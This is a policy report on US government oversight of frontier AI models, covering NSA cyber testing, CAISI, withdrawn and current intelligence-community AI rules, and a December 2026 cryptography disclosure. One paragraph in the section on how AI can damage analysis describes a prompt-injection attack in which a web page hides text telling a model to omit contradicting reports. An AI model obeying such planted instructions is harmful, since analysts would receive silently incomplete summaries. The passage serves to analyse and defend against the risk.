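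Officials next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which it had shown to the government before launch. Sources told Tom's Hardware that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn him against a public release without approval (*OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*). Axios reported that Altman agreed to the limits but told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model" (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

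The table lists the government's known interventions in American models during 2026.

| Date | Model | Intervention | Apparent basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Mythos 5, Fable 5 | controls on foreign access; Anthropic suspends both models | export controls |
| late June | GPT-5.6 | launch limited to about 20 approved organizations | request |
| late June | Mythos 5 | permission to supply about 100 companies and federal agencies | export controls |
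| summer to December | unreleased models | request to pause work on cryptography | request |
| not public | "several" models | rejected or pulled back | not public |

The numbers for late June come from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Fable 5 returned days later, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July. Defense One reported that by August the administration had also lifted the restrictions that had cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5.

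Officials made all of the June decisions before the new benchmarking process was due, so they restricted models without the threshold meant for deciding which ones to restrict. They may have had good evidence from CAISI or the NSA, but they haven't published any.

### What followed the August deadline

Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported, citing a White House official, that the agencies had finished the framework on time, and expected it to resemble the evaluations already under way. On 4 August the Office of the National Cyber Director showed the framework to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, but 高 reported more cautiously that participants were still discussing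 whether they needed another meeting to settle the details.

The White House chose not to publish the framework. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking but not the framework, and an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and it doesn't seem to have come out since. A small company that missed the meeting would have to decide whether to volunteer for testing without having read the framework.

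No agency appears to have publicly listed the developers that joined or the models that went through the process. In August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, wouldn't name any companies or say whether the agency had access to an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on 1 September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its most powerful hacking functions at first. That level comes from OpenAI's own risk scale, so it isn't evidence that the NSA designated Astra a covered frontier model, though it would be odd if the NSA hadn't.

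VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but didn't name them. If the report is right, a voluntary framework that explicitly bars licensing has turned into something close to licensing within about four months.

The framework leaves out open-weight models. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that this omission will be harder to defend as open models catch up. Testing before release matters more for these models because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied, whereas OpenAI can switch off a hosted model if it proves dangerous. The White House would have struggled to get Chinese developers to take part, but it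 could have asked American ones.

### Has the lead moved to the NSA?

The lead on testing frontier models for cyber risks has mostly moved from CAISI to the NSA. The Action Plan gave CAISI the lead on all national security risks, including cyber. Under the June order, the NSA's director decides which models are covered after consulting four groups of officials, which include neither CAISI nor the commerce secretary. The order lists Commerce only for designing the system, and BGR found that even this was added late in drafting. In August, the White House was still working out what NIST, CAISI's parent body, would do in the evaluations.

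The NSA also has advantages that CAISI can't easily match. It employs many of the government's best hackers and codebreakers, and it knows which weaknesses foreign services are looking for. Given CAISI's published work, VandeHei went too far in calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models this way. But CAISI is much smaller and may lose three senior officials to the White House.

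CAISI still has a role. It holds the agreements with developers, and companies reported their cryptographic discoveries to both CAISI and the NSA. The commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, was also the one who called Altman. The White House reportedly put no single official in charge of dealing with the companies and split the job among the National Cyber Director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, which might leave a developer unsure whose approval it needs.

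The shift makes testing less open. CAISI publishes its methods, so critics can argue about time limits or the choice of benchmarks. Nobody outside the government can do that with the NSA's process. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside reviewer to catch mistakes. Liu proposes that federally funded research centers with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

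Liu's centers can't take money from the developers, so they would be independent of them, but less independent of the NSA, because they work under contracts with its parent department. Still, a second team that repeated some of the tests would catch technical errors. The NSA could also publish how many models it tested, how long each test took and how many releases changed as a result, since these figures wouldn't help an attacker.

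Testing for risks other than hacking may have lost its mandate as well as its openness. The June order covers only cyber capabilities. Three days later, Trump rescinded NSM-25, including its orders to test models for nuclear, chemical and biological risks, and NSPM-11 didn't replace those orders. Testing for these risks now seems to depend on a recommendation in the Action Plan, CAISI's voluntary agreements, and whatever the classified annex contains.

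CAISI and the Energy Department may be doing as much of this work as before, but agencies with limited budgets tend to put presidential orders ahead of recommendations. The NSA's threshold would also miss a model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at biology. The GAO's results suggest that someone should be testing models for biological capabilities.

### The cryptography disclosure

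On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name the algorithms and are keeping their methods and the dates of discovery secret.

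The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a software company can't fix them with an update. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace those algorithms with NIST's post-quantum standards, which don't share these weaknesses and can withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The two companies plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had previously planned.

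The government had known for months. According to VandeHei, private talks began in the summer, and Google was involved to a lesser extent. The companies hadn't broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials asked them to pause this work, partly because China might steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies paused.

Anthropic handled earlier discoveries very differently. In July, its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, so Anthropic could publish them without putting anyone's data at risk.

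The public received confusing messages about the later weaknesses. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. On Wednesday, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, and eight large technology companies backed the call. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office denied that there was an "immediate and widespread threat". Cryptocurrency prices fell sharply.

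*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes Saturday's statement as an attempt to calm things down. In it, the companies said the weaknesses had nothing to do with Monday's attack. Even security experts had struggled to judge how serious the threat was.

The case is good evidence that developers will report a grave discovery without a legal duty to do so. At least two of them did, and the discovery stayed secret for months. But both companies also had an interest in acting this way, because they depend on the encryption that was at risk and neither wanted to be responsible for a leak. A finding that threatened only one company's next product would be a harder test of whether developers report voluntarily.

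It also shows how well the NSA can handle a conflict between its two jobs. A codebreaking agency that learns of a weakness in widely used encryption has a reason to keep it secret and exploit it. VandeHei reported that the NSA instead urged people to replace the algorithms, sooner than the companies expected. The agency may still benefit, because many foreign governments will take years to switch.

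The June order has no clear procedure for a case like this. Its framework covers access to models, and the clearinghouse it created coordinates patches for software flaws. The companies and officials seem to have improvised the rest, and they may not have agreed on everything. The joint statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, an argument against the pause that officials had requested.

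### Voluntary or compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing argue that it gets better cooperation. Testers need a developer's engineers to set up access, switch off safeguards and explain strange results, and a company forced to take part might do only the minimum. The December disclosure supports this argument. But the developer that most needs testing is probably the least willing to volunteer. Developers also have financial reasons to hesitate. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares in September, when a month's delay to a major model could have been expensive.

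Another argument against a law is that it would soon be out of date, because models quickly become too capable for existing tests to measure. That is a good reason to keep specific tests and scores out of legislation. Congress could still require testing and let an agency choose the methods, much as Trump did in his order.

The objection that seems to matter most to the White House is competition with China, since Chinese developers won't wait for an American license. But a fixed delay would do less harm than it might seem, and much less than an open-ended review. If developers kept training during a 30-day delay, each American release would come a month later, but the delay wouldn't grow with each new model. In May, CAISI estimated the American lead at about eight months, so the public would lose about an eighth of that lead. The government would lose none of it, because it would have the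 models during those 30 days.

The case for compulsory testing has become stronger because the present system is only partly voluntary. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, called it "soft compliance", according to 高, because companies can't really refuse once the White House decides that a model is a national security risk. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, by the lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, found no penalties for staying out, but warned that companies that do may miss out on government contracts and early access to models. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House asking it to explain its standards and the controls on Anthropic, and called for legislation with clear public rules.

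A law could give companies advance notice of the rules, a deadline for the government's answer and a way to appeal. Anthropic had none of these in June. But Congress may take years to pass such a law, and a president could keep using export controls and phone calls unless the same law limited those powers. Presidents rarely welcome such limits.

Developers disagree about how frontier models should be tested and regulated. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory tests, independent assessment and a government power to block dangerous models. OpenAI wants Congress to set one national standard that replaces state laws, while Anthropic would keep the state laws unless the federal standard is at least as strong. Google has proposed an independent body, supported by industry and supervised by the government, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early restrictions on open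 models. Nolan reported that smaller laboratories worry that a few large companies are shaping the rules and that "government-approved" closed models will crowd out the rest.

Unlike the United States, the European Union has binding rules with large penalties. Britain's testing is voluntary, like the American system, but Levi and colleagues consider it more institutionalized, with a permanent public body that tests models before release. CAISI was meant to be a similar body in the United States, but an intelligence agency now has that role for the most dangerous cyber models. The agency has the expertise but tends to be secretive.

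For now the administration is relying on companies' promises. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and stronger internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a continuation of self-regulation. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reminded the companies of the commitment in a statement on 5 December. Audits would be most useful if the auditors could compare a company's results with the government's, but the NSA's results are classified.

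## What rules protect civil liberties and the quality of analysis?

Rules for AI in intelligence work have to protect both the people whose calls, faces and travel records end up in agencies' systems and the officials who rely on the agencies' analysis. Biden's 2024 framework tried to protect both groups, but Trump withdrew it in June 2026 together with NSM-25. No replacement appears to be public. Agencies still have to obey older laws and directives, but most of these predate chatbots that can summarize intelligence reports.

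### The 2024 framework

The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) covered AI in national security systems. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency has a model that looks for travelers with links to terrorism. It flags 99% of real suspects and mistakenly flags 1% of everyone else. If 100 of a million travelers are real suspects, the model flags 99 of them and 9,999 innocent people, so nearly everyone it flags is innocent even though it is "99% accurate".

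| Part | Requirement | Example with the traveler model |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | nine bans, with no waivers | flagging people solely because they attended a lawful protest |
| High-impact uses | safeguards for AI that is a principal basis for risky decisions | using a flag to help decide who counts as a suspected terrorist |
| Minimum practices | 12 steps, including realistic tests, training and human oversight | running the model on past travelers and teaching officers how often a flag is wrong |
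| Inventory | a yearly list of high-impact uses for the national security adviser | an entry on the model's purpose, benefits and risks |
| Waivers | suspension of a minimum practice for up to a year, renewable | skipping the independent evaluation after an attack, to use the model at once |

Some of the bans added little to existing law, such as those on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech or "unlawfully" disadvantaging people because of their race or religion. Others went further. Agencies couldn't infer someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or use AI to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, such as protecting the health of consenting staff.

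One ban dealt directly with analysis, barring agencies from sending out reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader. Even with a warning, the Biden administration presumed that using AI alone to produce finished analysis was high-impact. The NGA's plan for fully machine-generated intelligence would therefore have needed warnings and probably the other safeguards too. But agencies could easily avoid the rule, because a report no longer rested solely on AI once an analyst had rewritten part of the draft. Most of the drafting help that the CIA plans for its analysts would have fallen outside the rule for this reason.

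The minimum practices took effect on 22 April 2025. Before using a high-impact tool, an agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and it had to give up the tool if the benefits didn't "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks. Where practicable, someone outside the development team had to evaluate the tool.

A chief AI officer could waive a practice if following it would increase risks to privacy or safety, seriously impede critical operations or gravely damage national security. The officer had to report each waiver to the department head and the national security adviser within three days. Every year, the DNI was supposed to publish the number of waivers across the Intelligence Community. No count seems to be public, so outsiders can't tell how strictly agencies applied the rules while they had them.

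### What is still in force

Trump's rescission of NSM-25's "associated guidance" did not touch the laws and orders that existed before it.

| Rule | What it does | Weak point where AI is concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | limits searches and protects speech | secret uses rarely reach a court |
| Surveillance law, chiefly the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act | puts some collection under court supervision | deals more with collecting and searching than with what a model infers |
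| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | governs intelligence activities, including how agencies handle information about Americans | older than modern AI |
| Title 50, section 3334m | requires AI policies, testing standards and chief AI officers | leaves much of the content to the DNI |
| ICD 505 | requires audits, labels and human responsibility | takes its minimum risk rules from the withdrawn framework |
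| ICD 203 | sets standards for all analysis | doesn't mention AI |

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the clearest example of the weakness in surveillance law. It lets agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies without individual warrants, and they incidentally collect some Americans' messages too. Rules govern when an analyst may search that collection for an American's name. It is less clear how those rules apply if a model reads the whole collection and brings an American's messages to the analyst's attention without anyone typing a name. The guidance on Americans' data that ICD 505 left for later might answer this, but it isn't clear whether that guidance exists.

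ICD 505, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, also requires agencies to tell recipients, for instance with a watermark, when AI "produced or substantially influenced" the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. This rule is broader than Biden's ban on unlabeled AI reports because it should cover an AI draft that an analyst has edited. People also remain responsible for the analysis and must be able to challenge and reject a model's recommendations.

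Section D.5.b of the directive requires the chief AI officer to set up a risk framework for the whole intelligence community that includes, "at a minimum", the Biden administration's 2024 restrictions and practices. If the officer finished that framework before June 2026, those rules may still apply as the community's own policy. If not, the section refers agencies to a document that no longer has any force. D.5.b is the only part of the directive that applies to free public chatbots that an agency hasn't modified and uses on the ordinary terms.

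Official websites don't settle the matter. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists ICD 505, but an ODNI notice online in July 2026 states that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction". *AI Ethics*, a list of documents on the community's own site, still included the 2024 framework that month. What seems to be a later version of the list, *SI Ethics*, calls it the "Framework to Advance SI Governance". The new name probably follows the September order that Robles (2026) reported on in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Someone apparently updated the wording and left a withdrawn document on the list, but this is weak evidence that agencies still follow it, because a search-and-replace would have had the same result.

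### What NSPM-11 puts in place

Under section 2(d) of NSPM-11, on accountability, national security agencies may not build or use AI that censors free speech or has an ideological bias put into it, and the same ban covers AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". This gives officials little help in deciding whether a particular tool is allowed, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal and the memorandum doesn't define "ideological bias". A manager could cite the ban on bias to remove a political slant from a model, or to change a model whose drafts the White House dislikes. ICD 203 should prevent the second use, since it forbids shaping analysis to suit a policy.

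The details were supposed to come in three documents, none of which seems to be public.

The governance policy under section 3(c) matters most for civil liberties. It must include reporting requirements and should, where appropriate, match the civilian rules, which still set minimum practices for high-impact AI. A policy that followed those rules closely would restore testing and human oversight for systems like the traveler model, but not necessarily the nine bans, which have no counterpart in the civilian rules.

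The joint risk strategy under section 5(e) is mainly about security. Its stated purpose is to keep critical AI systems confidential, intact and available. A model that screens travelers could meet all three conditions and still flag 9,999 innocent people.

The common testing methods under section 5(f) look more promising for analysis. If the CIA and the DIA measured errors the same way, each could learn from the other's results, and a vendor couldn't pick whichever test suited its product.

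The Action Plan proposed an IC Standard on AI Assurance, but no standard with that name appears to be public either. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported that the office was working in March on a policy framework with "accompanying standards", and the assurance standard may be one of them. To be useful, the assurance standard would have to require tests on realistic intelligence material, an acceptable error rate for each task, and new tests whenever the model changes. The DNI could also decide that the section 5(f) methods serve the same purpose.

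### How AI can damage analysis

The rules on analysis grew out of failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and in the estimate of Iraq's weapons. In 2004, Congress passed a law that requires checks on whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, according to the National Intelligence University's *NIU Research Short*. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015) now contains nine tradecraft standards, which the DNI reapproved in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. They apply to every analytic report, whether or not AI helped to write it.

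An ODNI standard signed in December 2024 covers how agencies must cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services, Federal News Network reported. Models sometimes invent sources, which is probably the easiest error to catch because a simple program can look up each report number and find the ones that don't exist. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder to catch because someone has to read it.

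An AI model can lose an analyst's uncertainty without stating anything false. ICD 203 defines "likely" as a 55–80% probability and "roughly even chance" as 45–55%. A model has learned from the writing of millions of people who use "likely" much more loosely, and it may swap one phrase for the other because the sentence reads better. Training it on old intelligence reports would help only partly, because the 2007 version of the directive asked analysts to state their confidence but didn't define the levels, and analysts and agencies used "confidence" inconsistently.

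A shared tool can also repeat one error across agencies. Readers trust a claim more when three agencies make it. Suppose a tool drops an important caveat from 5% of its summaries. If three agencies use different tools with unrelated errors, the chance that all three drop the same caveat is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000. If they use the same tool and it makes the same mistake each time, the chance is 1 in 20. All 18 agencies already use Osiris, the CIA's platform for open-source material. Buying from several vendors should reduce this risk, though by less than this calculation suggests, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

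Rivals can plant material to mislead the AI models that analysts use. Foreign services have long forged documents, and ICD 203 lists "possible denial and deception" among the things analysts should consider when they judge a source. With AI, a forger can also hide text in a web page that people don't see but a model reads, such as an instruction to leave out any report that contradicts the page. If the model obeys, the analyst gets a summary with no sign that anything is missing.

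### A dropped doubt

In another example involving the invented missile factory, a contractor who has been right before tells a CIA officer that a friend said missile production stopped in March. He adds that he isn't sure which production line the friend meant. An AI tool summarizes this as "A reliable contractor reports that missile production stopped in March."

That breaks the first tradecraft standard, in section D.6.e(1) of ICD 203, which requires reports to properly describe the quality and credibility of their sources. The directive lists a source's access to the information as one factor. The contractor had no direct access and doubted what he had heard, but the summary mentions only his good record. The omission may also conflict with Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which requires anyone who substantially changes a source's description to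 indicate and explain the change.

The effect on the final judgment can be large. Before the report arrived, the analyst thought there was a 20% chance that production had stopped, which is odds of 1 to 4. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely such a report would be if production had stopped than if it hadn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The ratio might be 12 for a firm report from a reliable source, which makes the odds 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. It might be 2 for a secondhand report that the source himself doubts, which makes the odds 1 to 2, or 33%. On ICD 203's scale, 75% is "likely" and 33% is "unlikely", so one missing sentence has reversed the conclusion.

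The analyst now also breaks the second standard, which requires analysts to explain the uncertainty behind major judgments, but does so in good faith because the summary gave no reason for doubt.

A supervisor who reads only the analyst's draft won't find the mistake. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI, It Needs to Prove It Can Assure* argues that agencies should define what a human reviewer has to verify. Here, the reviewer needed an instruction as specific as "compare each source's description with the original report." Agencies must also grade their products against ICD 203's standards, and ODNI has to report findings from its own reviews to Congress. But graders would also miss the dropped doubt unless they checked the original report.

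### Are the remaining safeguards enough?

Besides objecting to the loss of Biden's framework, EPIC criticized NSPM-11 for referring to the privacy of "American citizens". It pointed out that constitutional and privacy protections also cover noncitizens who count as "U.S. persons". The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, for example, protects lawful permanent residents, and a presidential memorandum can't change a statute. The risk is more practical than legal, because an engineer who builds privacy filters from the memorandum's wording might leave out millions of green card holders.

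Some civil liberties advocates had criticized Biden's rules too. The American Civil Liberties Union objected in 2024 that the rules left national security agencies to police themselves. The waivers support that view, since an agency's own AI officer granted them.

The administration says it has kept safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on NSPM-11 promises intelligence professionals the most advanced AI tools "while ensuring their responsible use", with clear lines of accountability. In the memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties.

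The emphasis on accountability has some merit, because an official named as responsible for a tool may take more care than a board that approves forms. But accountability works only if somebody discovers the harm, and a traveler who misses a flight after being wrongly flagged may never find out that a model was involved. Biden's inventories at least gave the White House a list of the high-impact tools agencies were using, and nothing public has replaced them yet.

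Nguyen and Horowitz gave mixed assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations. Horowitz thought the language on accountability would be "a meaningful step" if officials took it seriously. He had doubts because he believed that human accountability depends on people who respect institutional checks, and that this White House sees no limits on executive power. Nguyen, who was more sympathetic, described NSPM-11 as requiring both speed and safeguards, but warned that a standard's value depends on the means to verify it.

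Both want Congress to do more. Nguyen would write into law the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the assurance mechanisms and funding for independent evaluation. One clear advantage over either president's memorandum is that the next president couldn't cancel a law alone.

### Congress and the privacy board

Congress put some AI rules into law in section 3334m, which began as part of the intelligence authorization act for fiscal year 2023. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, a copy of the law with a summary, the DNI's policies must now cover audit documentation, tests for attacks and other weaknesses, and the tracking of linked systems when a model changes. The community's chief AI officer must set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places to run the tests. These duties remained in force after NSPM-11 because only Congress can repeal them.

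The authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defense bill. Some of the newer duties in section 3334m, such as the testing standards, probably come from that act.

The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would go further. Senator Tom Cotton reported the bill from the intelligence committee on 20 May 2026, and it went onto the Senate calendar. It has 11 sections on AI. The most relevant is section 702 (unrelated to the surveillance program of the same number), which deals with AI that helps choose targets for lethal strikes. The DNI would have 60 days to review the policies and 90 days to review every workflow that uses such AI. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's most authoritative assessments, would study how frontier models could introduce errors and how to catch them.

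After 180 days, the DNI would have to send the intelligence committees an unclassified report, possibly with a classified annex. The report would have to list the AI tools and state how much autonomy each has and whether a person must check its output before it goes out. It would also have to explain how users learn about a tool's limits, including the date its training data ends. This would be a much better account than anything agencies have published so far, but it would cover only targeting.

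Other sections concern labels on AI output in targeting, reports on novel uses of AI, changes to section 3334m, and standards for all-source analysis. Section 701 would let agencies share threat intelligence with AI companies in a three-year pilot program and would require the DNI to consult ODNI's civil liberties officer while planning it.

The 2027 bill doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, the next Congress will have to start again. In September, Nextgov also listed a bill on monitoring the use of AI under the Section 702 surveillance program.

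Outside Congress, the main independent check is supposed to be the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a five-member body that reviews counterterrorism programs. Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. A district judge found two of the removals unlawful, but the appeals court in Washington let them stand. It isn't clear whether the board has regained a quorum. Without one, it can't open new investigations or issue reports in its own name.

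Even a full board could review only counterterrorism work. It could examine the traveler model but probably not a tool that summarizes reports on a missile factory. ODNI's civil liberties officer has a broader remit. ICD 505 requires that officer to report on AI oversight at least once a year, but the report goes to the DNI, who is also in charge of getting agencies to adopt AI faster.
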